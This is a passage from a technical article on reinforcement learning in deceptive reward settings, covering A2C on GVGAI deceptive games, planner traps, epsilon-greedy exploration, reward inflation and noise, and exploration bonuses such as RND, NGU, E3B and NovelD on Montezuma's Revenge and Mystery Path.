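where $K$ is the number of arms, $\Delta$ is now the reward gap between the best arm and $j$, and $\pi_1$ and $\pi_j$ are their initial probabilities. Mei and Osband describe this as logarithmic, and it is logarithmic in the ratio of the two probabilities. But $1-\pi_j$ is in the denominator, so the bound still grows quickly as the policy approaches certainty.

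In simulations on three arms, the gap between the two best rewards ranged from 0.5 down to 0.01. Escape time grew roughly in proportion to the inverse of the gap for delightful policy gradient, and faster than that for ordinary policy gradient.

Mei and Osband also tested it on a neural network with MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. The network earned a reward of 1 for naming the digit correctly and 0 otherwise. They first trained it to give the same wrong answer to every image, for between 1 and 10,000 steps, and then gave each method 10,000 steps to recover. Over 100 runs per setting, the final error of the delightful version hardly depended on how long the bad training had lasted, while the error of ordinary policy gradient rose steadily with it. This is good evidence that the method can recover from bad training in a network with shared parameters. But each image requires only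 one choice, and the right choice is rewarded immediately, so the test doesn't involve a long search.

Shared parameters can also make the method fail. In Mei and Osband's counterexample, the agent lands in one of two states with equal probability and has the same probability $p$ of choosing a risky action in both. The action pays 10 in one state and −100 in the other, and the safe alternative pays 0. The expected reward is $-45p$, so the agent should never take the risk, and ordinary policy gradient learns this. In the zero-temperature limit, the update is proportional to $p(1-p)(1-11p)$, which is positive until $p$ reaches 1/11, so the agent settles there and loses about 4 points per episode on average. At a temperature of 1 it settles near $p = 0.116$ and loses about 5. The agent keeps taking the risk because the method discounts bad outcomes of rare actions, including the −100 that makes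 this action a bad choice.

The corridor also has a shared parameter. At $p = 0.5$ the two moves on each square have equal surprisal and opposite advantages, so their weights add up to 1. The delightful update is then exactly half the ordinary gradient, and the agent still sets off to the left.

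## Games built to deceive: A2C takes the nearer coins

The policies in the corridor and the bandit have at most three parameters. A2C usually trains a neural network that takes an image of the whole game as input, which could in principle learn that coins are worth collecting wherever they are. Bontrager and colleagues tested A2C on four small arcade games whose rewards lead the agent away from the best strategy.

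The games run in General Video Game AI (GVGAI), a framework with more than 150 simple arcade games that both learning agents and planning programs can play. For each game, the researchers trained five A2C agents from different random starting points, using the standard network and settings for Atari games and no exploration bonus. In preliminary runs of 20 million frames, training usually settled within 2 million, so they stopped at 5 million. They evaluated A2C over 150 plays of each game and watched videos to see what it had learned.

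### A short route and a long one

In DeceptiCoins, the agent chooses between two routes to an exit. The left route starts next to the agent and holds a few coins. The right route holds more coins, but they are further away. Once the agent enters a route, it can't go back, so it does best by ignoring the near coins and going right.

The three levels present the same choice on increasingly large maps, and A2C's average scores were 5.0, 3.79 and 2.0. It learned the right-hand route on the first two levels, though the second took several times longer. The planners' scores on the second level suggest that the near route was worth 2 points there and the far one 4. If so, an average of 3.79 means that A2C took the far route in about nine games out of ten. On the third level it took the near coins, while the best planning program scored 4.0.

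On the third level, the agents' scores dropped sharply early in training. The videos suggest that the agents had learned to value coins and were trying to collect all of them, but had not learned that the first coin would shut them into the left route. They moved back and forth between the two entrances before settling on the left. An untrained agent usually ends up there anyway, because it starts next to that entrance.

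These results fit the corridor calculation, in which distance alone turns the gradient towards the small reward. But a larger map also makes the far coins harder to find, even with no near ones. Bontrager and colleagues didn't test a version without the near coins, so we can't tell how much of the failure on the third level comes from deception and how much from sparse reward.

### Flower: getting faster and scoring less

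In Flower, a game with no fork, a few seeds grow around the map, each worth 0 points at first and 10 when fully grown. When the agent collects a flower and steps away, a new seed starts growing in the same spot. The best strategy is to collect each flower as soon as it reaches 10 points.

A2C's score rose while the agents were learning where the flowers were, then fell suddenly. They had found a circuit through all the flowers and were running it faster and faster, which left the flowers no time to grow. Suppose a flower were worth 2 points after 10 ticks of the game clock and 10 points after 20. An agent collecting it every 10 ticks would earn 4 points in 20 ticks, while one that waited the full 20 would earn 10. A2C finished with an average of 228.86, while the best planner scored 604.99.

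The score falls here, whereas in the corridor the agent's return rises all the way into the trap, from 0.55 to 0.90. Small steps along an exact gradient can't reduce the quantity they maximise, so a long fall in the total score means that the algorithm is maximising something else or estimating the gradient badly. Both are possible here. Discounting favours a few points now over more points later. The gradient estimates may also be poor, because A2C added up only five steps of real reward before relying on the critic, which had learned its estimates from agents that never waited. Bontrager and colleagues give an explanation of the second kind, that the agent updates its expectations to match its new speed and loses what it had learned when it was slower. They didn't test the two explanations separately.

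### Invest: a corner used as a clock

In Invest, the agent collects a few coins and can then invest points with three bankers by walking into them. A banker takes the points, disappears and later returns with a larger payment. The best strategy is to invest with all three as often as possible. The last column below shows the value of one investment when the agent makes it, assuming a discount factor of 0.99, the usual setting for A2C.

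| Banker | Takes | Pays back | Delay in ticks | Profit | Discounted profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 3 | 5 | 30 | 2 | 0.70 |
| Red | 7 | 15 | 60 | 8 | 1.21 |
| Blue | 5 | 10 | 90 | 5 | −0.95 |

Untrained agents bumped into all three bankers by accident and scored fairly well. Training then taught them to avoid the immediate loss, and their scores dropped. They gave up the blue banker first, then the red, then the green, in order from longest delay to shortest. At this discount factor, they were right to give up the blue banker, whose payment comes too late to make up for the initial loss, but wrong to give up the red one, which offers the best return with or without discounting.

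The agents later returned to the green banker, and all five learned to collect the coins, invest with the banker, run to a far corner and wait there until the banker came back. Some always used the top corner and others the bottom one. Waiting beside the banker would have let them reinvest sooner.

Bontrager and colleagues noticed that the walk to the corner took about as long as the banker's delay, so the agent's position could indicate how much time had passed. A payment 30 ticks away is far beyond the five steps of reward that A2C adds up, so the decision to invest gets credit only if the critic's estimate rises along the way. The critic can learn that reaching the corner means a payment is close. No place on the map was far enough away to time the other bankers' delays, and the researchers suggest that agents might have learned to use those bankers on a larger board.

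They also call the routine a superstition, after B. F. Skinner's 1948 experiments in which pigeons, fed at times unrelated to their behaviour, developed elaborate movements as if the movements brought the food. But the clock explanation can account for the routine without assuming that the agent treats the corner as a cause of the payment. Changing the banker's delay after training would help show what the agent had learned, but they didn't try this.

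A2C scored 69.6 on Invest, better than five of the six planners.

### WaferThinMints: one mint too many

In WaferThinMints, each mint is worth 1 point and adds to a green bar on the agent. The bar is full after nine mints, and a tenth kills the agent and costs 20 points. A waiter keeps leaving mints at random and can trap the agent into eating one. The best strategy is to avoid mints for most of the game, then eat up to nine near the end.

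A2C's average was −6.21, worse than any planner's. A game that ends in death scores about −11, and other games can't score below zero, so the agents must have died in more than half of their games. They rushed to the room with the first mints, ate those, and then tried to avoid the rest until the waiter trapped them. They seemed to judge the danger partly by where they were, and it's unclear whether they used the green bar at all. This was the only game in which training hadn't settled after 5 million frames, so the low score may be partly due to too little training.

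### Planners fall for different tricks

The six planning programs do no training beforehand. Each has a forward model, a copy of the game that it can use to try out moves before making them, and 40 milliseconds to choose each move. Their average scores were:

| Game | A2C | A* | Greedy search | Monte Carlo tree search | NovelTS | Return42 | YBCriber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeceptiCoins 1 | 5.0 | 3.36 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
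| DeceptiCoins 2 | 3.79 | 3.54 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| DeceptiCoins 3 | 2.0 | 1.33 | 1.23 | 1.99 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Invest | 69.6 | 17.53 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 190.12 | 10.91 |
| Flower | 228.86 | 604.99 | 6.83 | 392.73 | 298.51 | 329.73 | 300.73 |
| Mints | −6.21 | 1.92 | −5.15 | 5.73 | 8.75 | −2.66 | 5.2 |

No program does well on every game. YBCriber has the best scores on DeceptiCoins but scores poorly on Invest. Return42 is far ahead on Invest but loses points on the mints. Return42 learns rules about the game as it plays and gradually relies on them more than on the forward model, which is a poor strategy when mints suddenly become deadly. A high score doesn't always mean that a program recognized the deception. Bontrager and colleagues suspect that some planners beat A2C on Flower only because they were slower at collecting flowers. They also say that A2C and the planners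 aren't directly comparable, since A2C gets training time and the planners get the rules.

An earlier study makes the same point on a larger scale. Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues (2018), in *Deceptive Games*, ran 36 planners ten times each on eleven levels and set a standard of rational play for each level. No planner met the standard on every level. Greedy search came 33rd overall but met it in nine of ten games of Butterflies, where the top-ranked planner managed only two. The researchers argue that with unlimited computation and full knowledge of the rules, no game could deceive a planner, because it could check every sequence of moves. Real planners take shortcuts, and each shortcut can be exploited. They describe three kinds of trap:

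- A **greed trap** exploits planners that look only a short way ahead. In SisterSaviour, killing a hostage earns 2 points and rescuing one earns 1, but only an agent that rescues all three can defeat the enemies, which are worth 14 points each. Only 14 of 360 games met the standard.
- A **smoothness trap** exploits the assumption that good plans resemble other good plans. In DeceptiZelda, the valuable exit lies beyond a corridor where most plans end in death, so a planner that samples a few plans has little reason to look further. On the first level, only 4 of 360 games met the standard.
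- A **generality trap** exploits rules that hold almost all the time, such as "mints are good".

A level built around one trap can also contain a second. Twenty-six planners reached the top score on the mints when the level had no exit, but only eight did after the designers added an exit that won the game immediately.

### Four kinds of deception

Bontrager and colleagues propose four types of deception for learning agents, one for each game, and say the list is incomplete. They call the problem in DeceptiCoins a **lack of hierarchical understanding**. A person sees one choice between two routes, while A2C chooses each step separately. If a whole route counted as one action, the game would become a two-armed bandit, where the exact policy gradient always favours the better arm. WaferThinMints involves **subverted generalization**, because after nine good mints the agent predicts that the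 tenth will be good too. Invest involves **delayed reward**, since the reward comes long after the action that earned it. Flower involves **delayed gratification**, since the agent must pass up points available immediately.

The types describe the games better than they describe the learner's failures. Flower and Invest belong to different types, but both require A2C to connect an action with points that arrive many steps later, and its score fell during training in both. Only DeceptiCoins and Flower fit the usual pattern of a small reward that draws the agent away from a larger one. In Invest, an immediate loss of points drives the agent away, and in WaferThinMints the same object changes from a reward to a penalty.

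### Does Q-learning fall into the same trap?

A2C's trouble comes partly from evaluating each action as if the agent will follow its current policy afterwards. Q-learning assumes the agent will next take the action with the highest estimated value. If an agent reaches a distant treasure even occasionally, Q-learning can pass the treasure's value back along the route, even if the agent usually acts poorly. In the corridor, an agent moving at random reaches the large reward in one episode out of ten, which is enough for Q-learning to learn that going right is better.

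But the agent still has to reach the treasure. Q-learning usually explores with an $\varepsilon$-greedy rule, taking a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise the action with the highest estimated value. Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, analyse such learners on a grid where the goal is 13 moves away and an episode lasts exactly 13 moves. They compare three versions of the grid: one with a reward only at the goal, one that adds a trail of small rewards leading to the goal, and one with a trail leading into the wrong corner.

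Their measure of difficulty is the myopic exploration gap,

$$\alpha = \max_{\pi'} \frac{V^{\pi'} - V^{\pi}}{\sqrt{c}},$$

where $\pi$ is the current greedy policy, $\pi'$ is any alternative, and $c$ measures how rarely exploration around $\pi$ produces the experience needed to compare the two. The number of episodes needed to abandon a bad policy grows as $1/\alpha^2$. Take four actions, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a small reward every two steps. With the helpful trail, $1/\alpha^2$ is at most about a million. With the misleading trail it is also modest until the agent has collected every small reward. After that it jumps to about $3 \times 10^{21}$, because the agent would have to make up to 13 particular random moves in a row.

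The misleading trail is also worse than no trail for an agent that starts without preferences. At first, such an agent picks the right move one time in four, so a particular sequence of 13 moves comes up about once in 67 million episodes. Once the trail has given it a firm habit of going elsewhere, it picks each of those moves only one time in forty, and the same sequence comes up about once in $7 \times 10^{20}$ episodes.

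### Two goals on a frozen lake

The FrozenLake test in *Reward Inflation* (October 2026) shows how much the amount of exploration matters. A Q-learning agent trains for 2 million steps on slippery ice with holes. A run counts as trapped if the final policy reaches the near goal, worth 0.25, more often than the far goal, worth 1.

The researchers compared two exploration schedules, with 32 runs each. In both, $\varepsilon$ falls steadily from 1 to 0.01. Six runs (18.8%) ended up trapped when it fell over the first million steps, and none did when it fell over all 2 million. On this grid, an agent that starts out moving entirely at random has a good chance of finding the far goal, and more time to explore was enough to prevent the trap.

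The purpose of the test was to find the cost of reward inflation, a technique that multiplies rewards by a factor that grows during training. At a rate of 50%, for example, the factor grows by half every 100,000 steps. The agent stores each reward at the size it had when it was collected, so recent rewards count for more than old ones. The shares of trapped runs were:

| Inflation rate | Fast decay of $\varepsilon$ | Slow decay of $\varepsilon$ |
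|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.8% | 0% |
| 1% | 15.6% | 0% |
| 5% | 31.2% | 0% |
| 10% | 28.1% | 0% |
| 50% | 93.8% | 59.4% |
| 100% | 100% | 96.9% |

An outdated estimate of the far goal's value may explain why the damage appears between 10% and 50% inflation. The far goal is worth four times as much as the near one, but at 50% inflation, a new visit to the near goal earns more than a visit to the far goal did about 340,000 steps earlier. An agent that stays away from the far goal for that long can come to value the near one more. At 10%, this reversal takes about 1.45 million steps, most of the training run. The differences among the lower rates are too small to mean much with 32 runs.

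On the ordinary FrozenLake map, which has a single goal, 50% inflation raised the success rate from 0.478 to 0.584. For DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, 2% inflation raised the average human-normalised score on 30 Atari games by 11.5%. Adapting faster to recent experience helps on many tasks, but at high inflation rates it also makes the agent more likely to collect a nearby reward.

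An agent can score poorly on a two-goal task because it learns too slowly, even if it isn't trapped. Miskala-Dinç and Prins (2026), in *ReversedQ*, tested a variant of Q-learning on a task with two combination locks, one worth 0.25 and the other 1. The variant averaged 9.5% on a scale where random play scores 0 and the best possible play 100%. Its score rose to 78.8% after they changed it to update its estimates backwards from the end of each episode, use new information sooner and start from less inflated estimates. They attribute the original low score to slow learning.

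### Adding noise to the reward

In *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation*, Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025) add random noise to every reward to try to stop agents settling too early. The noise is normally distributed with mean zero, so on average it favours no state or action. Its standard deviation starts at 1 and shrinks to zero, by default over the first 30% of training. They tested the method with PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns from stored experience and maximises reward plus entropy.

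They prove that the noise makes the networks' outputs more varied, and argue that the agent's trajectories become more varied too. More varied trajectories don't guarantee that an agent will reach any particular distant state, but the gains in their experiments were large. On a task where a robot arm earns a reward only when a block is close to its target, plain PPO scored 0 and PPO with noise scored 40.3. On a task that rewarded a simulated four-legged robot in proportion to the distance it covered, noise raised PPO's score from 187 to 713. Methods that reward agents for novelty often learned faster, and one scored 78.0 on the block task, but they need extra networks or calculations.

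Most of these tasks have no tempting small reward. The closest to a deceptive task is MountainCar, in which a car has to climb out of a valley. It earns 1 point at the top and loses a little for every push of the engine. An agent that has never reached the top therefore scores best by doing nothing, and plain SAC settled on that. With noise added, SAC found the top and learned to climb to it. The researchers didn't run this test with PPO. Penalties also stop agents from exploring in a game called Mystery Path.

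The three-armed bandit suggests that such noise can help a policy-gradient agent only if it comes early, before the policy has settled on an arm. A random extra reward of 1 raises the logit of the arm just drawn by 0.67 times the step size when all three arms are equally likely, but by only 0.02 times the step size when the policy already picks that arm 98% of the time. In the corridor, a random push could carry the agent from $p = 0.5$ past the minimum at 0.54, after which the gradient leads to the large reward, but it could just as easily push the agent the other way. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the method struggles when rewards are extremely sparse or tasks extremely long, since noise doesn't direct the agent's search.

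## Montezuma's Revenge and Mystery Path: paying agents for novelty

An exploration bonus, or intrinsic reward, is extra reward that the algorithm gives an agent for reaching something new. It gives the agent a reason to go somewhere in particular, which random noise does not. Researchers have tried many of these bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari 2600 game in which the player moves through rooms full of traps. The game's scoring is sparse and deceptive.

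### Four keys and six doors

The first level has 24 rooms, four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, but only once. To finish the level, the player has to enter a room behind two doors, so it must arrive there with two keys. The other four doors are easier to find, and opening one earns points immediately. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that the agent must therefore pass up two of those four rewards. If it opens every door it comes to, it runs out of keys and can't finish the level.

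*Memory Based Trajectory-conditioned Policies for Learning from Sparse Rewards* (Guo, Choi and colleagues, 2020) maps the two routes. An agent that uses its first keys on doors in the middle of the map gains a small reward each time, but is then unlikely to open the doors on the bottom floor, which lead to a store of diamonds and the next level. As with the first coin in DeceptiCoins, the agent can't undo the choice.

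Rewards in Montezuma's Revenge can be hundreds of steps apart even under perfect play. A random agent picks up the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. Even so, agents without an exploration bonus reliably reach about 2,500 points. To score much higher, an agent needs a bonus that draws it from room to room and makes saving a key worth more than opening a door.

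### The count bonus

With an exploration bonus, the agent trains on the sum

$$r_t = e_t + \beta\, i_t,$$

where $e_t$ is the reward from the game (the extrinsic reward), $i_t$ is the bonus and $\beta$ is its weight. Researchers still judge the agent by $e_t$ alone. The simplest bonus uses the visitation count $N(s)$, the number of times the agent has been in state $s$ during training:

$$\beta\, i_t = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s_t)}}.$$

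The first visit to a state earns $\beta$, the fourth earns half of that and the hundredth a tenth.

The maze with the apple and the treasure shows when this is enough. At the fork, the apple turn was worth 1 and the treasure turn only 0.1, because the agent reached the treasure, worth 10, once in a hundred tries. Suppose that a typical try takes it 20 squares into the treasure passage before time runs out. On the $n$th trip, those squares add $20\beta/\sqrt{n}$ in bonuses. Ignoring discounting and the small bonuses left on the well-worn route to the apple, the treasure turn is the better choice as long as

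$$0.1 + \frac{20\beta}{\sqrt{n}} > 1, \qquad\text{or}\qquad n < \left(\frac{20\beta}{0.9}\right)^2.$$

| Weight $\beta$ | Bonus on the first trip | Trips before the apple is better again | Chance of reaching the treasure in those trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.8 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 4 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 123 | 71% |
| 1 | 20 | 493 | 99% |

The number of trips grows with the square of the weight, so a modest change in $\beta$ can determine whether the agent escapes. But a weight as large as $\beta = 1$ makes the first trip down any unexplored passage of 20 squares earn more than the treasure does, so an agent that has found the treasure may leave it for a dead end.

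The table understates the chances of success in one respect, because squares just beyond the agent's usual reach keep their full bonus and give it a reason to go a little further each time. It overstates them in another, because reaching the treasure once isn't enough. Before the bonuses fade, the agent has to learn the way well enough to succeed more than one time in ten.

The keys in Montezuma's Revenge are a harder case than the maze. Opening a nearby door earns points and leads to new places, so the score and the novelty bonus can both reward using a key too early. The agent earns no bonus for what lies behind the last two doors until it has opened them. Burda and colleagues found that their agent had too little incentive to save its keys and did so only rarely, by accident.

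### When no screen appears twice

Counting works in a small maze, but an Atari agent sees images, and most images come up at most once. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) introduced a substitute, the pseudo-count. A density model estimates how probable each image is, given the images so far. Let $\rho$ be its estimate for an image, and $\rho'$ its estimate after one more round of training on that same image. The pseudo-count is

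$$\hat N = \frac{\rho}{\rho' - \rho}.$$

An extra example hardly changes the estimate for a familiar image, so the image's pseudo-count is high. If the model only recorded frequencies, and an image had come up 4 times in 1,000, then $\rho$ would be 4/1,000 and $\rho'$ would be 5/1,001, giving a pseudo-count of 4.02. A better model also gives a positive pseudo-count to a new image that resembles earlier ones. With this bonus, a DQN agent explored 15 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge and scored 6,600 in its best game.

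Another approach gives the agent a bonus reward for reaching outcomes that a model can't yet predict, since predictions tend to improve with experience. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) describes an early version for 14 Atari games. The agents often kept improving after ordinary $\varepsilon$-greedy agents had levelled off, but the bonus lowered the score on Q*bert. In that game, the model couldn't adapt quickly to a sudden change in appearance, so nearly every state earned about the same bonus.

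Prediction-error bonuses have a well-known weakness called the "noisy TV" problem. A television showing static stays unpredictable however long the agent watches it, so the agent keeps receiving a bonus for watching. Burda and colleagues saw something similar in Montezuma's Revenge. Their version of the game sometimes repeats the previous action at random, so an agent at the edge of a room can't predict whether it will cross into the next one. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next state learned to go back and forth between two rooms. It scored 400, while PPO with no bonus scored 2,497.

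### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues' own bonus, random network distillation (RND), replaces the prediction about the future with one that has a fixed answer:

1. The algorithm creates a target network $f$ with random weights and never trains it. This network turns each screen into a list of numbers.
2. A second network, the predictor $\hat f$, learns to reproduce those numbers on the screens that the agent visits.
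3. The bonus for a screen is the predictor's squared error, $\|\hat f(s) - f(s)\|^2$.
4. The algorithm divides the bonus by a running estimate of how much the bonus returns vary, which keeps its scale similar across games and over time.
5. PPO trains the agent on the game's reward plus the bonus.

The target network's outputs are arbitrary, but they are always the same for the same screen. This means the predictor's targets contain no randomness, and its error is large mainly on kinds of screens it has rarely been trained on. To check this, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on images of handwritten zeros mixed with varying numbers of another digit. The more examples of the other digit they included in training, the smaller the predictor's error on new images of that digit.

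They also let the bonus return continue into the next game, while the score return stops when a game ends. If losing ended all future bonuses, the agent would avoid any risky jump that might lead to a new room. If the score return continued too, the agent could collect a reward near the start, lose on purpose and repeat. PPO therefore needs two critics, which can also use different discount factors. Raising the discount factor for the score from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved results, but raising the one for the bonus made them worse.

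Without any reward from the game, agents trained on the bonus reached more than half of the 24 rooms. With both kinds of reward, the best agent often found 22 rooms. In one run, an agent visited all 24 and finished the level once, and its best game in that run scored 17,500.

It's hard to predict when an RND bonus will fade. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) criticises RND for this. The bonus is an error, measured as the distance between network outputs rather than as a count, and how fast it shrinks depends on how the predictor trains. We therefore can't make a table for RND like the table of trips for the maze.

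### Bonuses that start afresh in each episode

Once a place has lost its novelty, a bonus based on all of training gives the agent little reason to return, even if there is more to find beyond it. Go-Explore, the subject of the next section, deals with this by returning to remembered states. *Never Give Up* (Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) kept the bonus but based part of it on a memory that is emptied at the start of every episode. Its agent, NGU, can therefore earn a bonus for returning to a place it has visited thousands of times, but only once per episode.

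NGU first turns each screen $x_t$ into a short description $f(x_t)$. To learn these descriptions, a network looks at two consecutive screens and guesses which action led from one to the other. Things the agent can't affect, such as passing traffic, don't help with the guess, so the network tends to leave them out. The episodic bonus compares the new description with its nearest neighbours in the memory, the set $N_k$:

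$$\hat n_t = \sum_{m \in N_k} K\big(f(x_t),\, m\big), \qquad \text{episodic bonus} = \frac{1}{c + \sqrt{\hat n_t}}.$$

The similarity $K$ is 1 for an identical description and about 0.001 for one at a typical distance, and $c$ is a small constant. The sum $\hat n_t$ is therefore an approximate count, and a place with four exact matches in the memory gets a bonus of about one half. NGU multiplies this bonus by a factor between 1 and 5, which is higher when the RND error is above average. As states become familiar over training, the factor falls to 1 and the episodic bonus remains.

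Two other episodic bonuses matter for Mystery Path. E3B, short for exploration via elliptical episodic bonuses, also uses learned descriptions $\phi(o)$ of each observation. Its bonus is

$$b_t = \phi(o_t)^\top C_{t-1}^{-1}\,\phi(o_t), \qquad C_{t-1} = \sum_{i \le t-1} \phi(o_i)\phi(o_i)^\top + \lambda I,$$

where the sum covers the current episode and $\lambda$ is a small constant. The matrix $C$ records which directions the descriptions have already taken, and a description that points in a new direction earns more. If every square of a grid had its own separate feature, the bonus would be $1/(n+\lambda)$ after $n$ earlier visits in that episode.

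NovelD pays for crossing from familiar ground to unfamiliar ground. If $w$ is the RND error and $c$ is a constant, the bonus is

$$b_t = \max\big(w(o_{t+1}) - c\,w(o_t),\ 0\big)$$

on the first visit to $o_{t+1}$ in an episode, and zero on later visits. E3B pays something at every step, while NovelD pays at relatively few.

### Scores and frame budgets

The average scores below come from Burda and colleagues and from a comparison by Guo and colleagues. PPO+CoEX learns to locate the agent on the screen and adds a count bonus.

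| Agent | Frames (billions) | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! | Venture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | – | 4,753 | 6,464 | 1,188 |
| PPO, no bonus | 2 | 2,497 | 0 | 0 |
| RND | 2 | 8,152 | −3 | 1,859 |
| RND, larger run | 16 | 10,070 | – | – |
| PPO+CoEX | 2 | 11,618 | – | 1,916 |
| NGU | 35 | 10,400 | 8,400 | 1,700 |
| Agent57 | 100 | 9,352 | 18,756 | 2,623 |

At 60 frames a second, 2 billion frames is about a year of continuous play, and 100 billion is more than fifty years. Scores on Montezuma's Revenge hardly change between 2 billion frames and 100 billion, while scores on Pitfall! rise from nothing to nearly three times the human average. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the agents differ in many ways besides their bonuses. In Pitfall!, NGU had to cross 14 rooms before it found its first reward, and a persistent bonus solved this sparse-reward problem.

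NGU's results suggest why Montezuma's Revenge is different. NGU trains 32 policies in one network, with bonus weights from 0 to 0.3, and reports the score of the policy with weight 0. In most games this policy does at least as well as the most exploratory one, but in Montezuma's Revenge the exploratory policy scored higher. Badia and colleagues explain that scoring above 16,000 requires reaching the second level, which takes many moves that look bad in the short run and some that the agent can't undo. The weight-0 policy remained trapped because it couldn't learn the better play that the exploratory policy had found.

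Better information about the agent's position doesn't remove the problem either. Guo and colleagues gave PPO a count bonus based on the agent's true location, read from the game's memory. The agent averaged 12,338 points after 3.2 billion frames, and they observed that it didn't explore enough to make the best use of its keys. With the same bonus and number of frames, an agent that also imitated its own past trajectories scored more than 20,000.

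*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) extends NGU with a bandit algorithm that chooses which of the 32 policies to run in each episode, based on recent scores. Each policy has its own bonus weight and its own discount factor, between 0.99 and 0.9999. A reward 500 steps away keeps less than 1% of its value at 0.99 and about 95% at 0.9999. Agent57 was the first learning agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set. It beat the benchmark on 51 games within 5 billion frames but needed 78 billion for Skiing, where the reward comes only at the end of the run.

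Later work has tried to reach such results with less experience. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) keeps NGU's bonus and, as the title indicates, cuts the amount needed by a factor of 200. RND was still a standard point of comparison in 2025 and 2026. With RND and most other bonuses, the agent has to reach a new state before it can earn the bonus there and learn that the state is attractive. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which includes tests on Atari, addresses this weakness. It computes a bonus from the errors of several networks and adds it to the estimated value of each action, so an action is very likely to look promising before the agent has tried it.

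### Do bonuses help on other games?

High scores on Montezuma's Revenge don't show that a bonus works in general, because researchers often tune their methods on that game. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) compared several bonuses using the same learner, an improved version of DQN called Rainbow, trained for 200 million frames each time.

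On Montezuma's Revenge, the bonuses clearly beat $\varepsilon$-greedy exploration. The oldest bonus, the pseudo-count, reached about 5,000 points and did as well as the newer ones. But on five of six other hard games, the bonuses did no better than $\varepsilon$-greedy, and on one of these, Gravitar, they did much worse. On games where exploration is easy, the pseudo-count usually lowered the score, while RND only matched $\varepsilon$-greedy. The researchers suggest that much of the apparent progress on the hard games came from better learning algorithms rather than better exploration.

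This test put RND at a disadvantage because it left out the separate critics and other techniques that Burda and colleagues used, and ran for 200 million frames, a tenth of their usual budget. But a later test with PPO gave a similar result. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022), Chen, Hong and colleagues trained PPO with and without RND on 61 Atari games. Averaged over the games, a run with RND had a 0.49 probability of beating a run without it, so adding RND on an unfamiliar game was about as likely to hurt as to help.

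### Mystery Path: staying safe costs nothing

Mystery Path is a small grid game with an invisible path from a fixed start to a visible goal. Reaching the goal earns 1 point. If the agent steps off the path, it falls and returns to the start. The path stays the same throughout an episode, which lasts at most 128 steps, and changes in the next one. A good player therefore tries out squares, remembers which ones are on the path, and retraces them after each fall.

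*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, from August 2026, describes what happens when the agent also loses 1/128 of a point for each step off the path. A perfect run never leaves the path, so it still earns exactly 1 point. No agent can know the path in advance, so even a good one will fall sometimes, but the loss is small. The best agents fell about seven times per episode and lost about 0.05 points.

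Early in training, an agent that falls 30 times in an episode loses 0.23 points, so it has to reach the goal almost one time in four to do better than an agent that stays on safe squares and earns zero. The researchers trained PPO with six kinds of network, five of which have memory that carries information between steps. Each success rate in the table is an average over ten runs of 20 million steps.

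| Network | No penalty, no bonus | Penalty, no bonus | Penalty with E3B | Penalty with NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| No memory | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

With the penalty and no bonus, every network ended with a success rate of zero. The agents stopped falling, stayed on safe squares and let the time run out. Their critics correctly predicted a return of zero, so their experience gave them no signal to change their behavior. They had never reached the goal in any evaluation, so they had not forgotten an earlier success. Agents with a bonus first reached the goal within 10,000 steps.

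Escaping the trap did not guarantee a good score. Only RetNet and GatedDeltaNet reached success rates of 0.55 to 0.60, about the same as with a bonus and no penalty. The GRU and LSTM agents started exploring again but rarely succeeded, apparently because they couldn't retain the path they had found.

Per step, E3B's bonus was 2.6 times the penalty and NovelD's only 0.3 times, yet GatedDeltaNet did equally well with both. The researchers conclude that the bonus doesn't work by outweighing the penalty, but that doesn't quite follow, because an agent is penalized only when it falls. If 0.3 is an average over all steps, NovelD's bonuses could total up to 38 times the penalty in a 128-step episode, while the GatedDeltaNet agents fell about seven times. NovelD also concentrates its bonus on a few steps, where it could be larger than the penalty. Shrinking both bonuses until the agents stopped escaping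 could settle the question.

A second experiment is closer to the usual kind of deceptive reward. Instead of a penalty, the agent received 0.1/128 of a point each time it re-entered a square. Even an agent that did this forever would collect a discounted total of only 0.16, far less than the 1 point at the goal. But without an exploration bonus, the success rate fell to between 0.02 and 0.07 for the networks with memory. E3B raised it back to 0.55 for RetNet and 0.62 for GatedDeltaNet.

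A similar penalty did no such damage in another game, where the agent has to remember an object and choose the matching one at a junction. The researchers attribute this to the game having no safe place to rest without penalty, but their appendix describes an action that incurs none. More likely, an agent guessing at the junction already wins half the time, so it finds the reward long before the penalty can discourage it.

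### Noise that never becomes familiar

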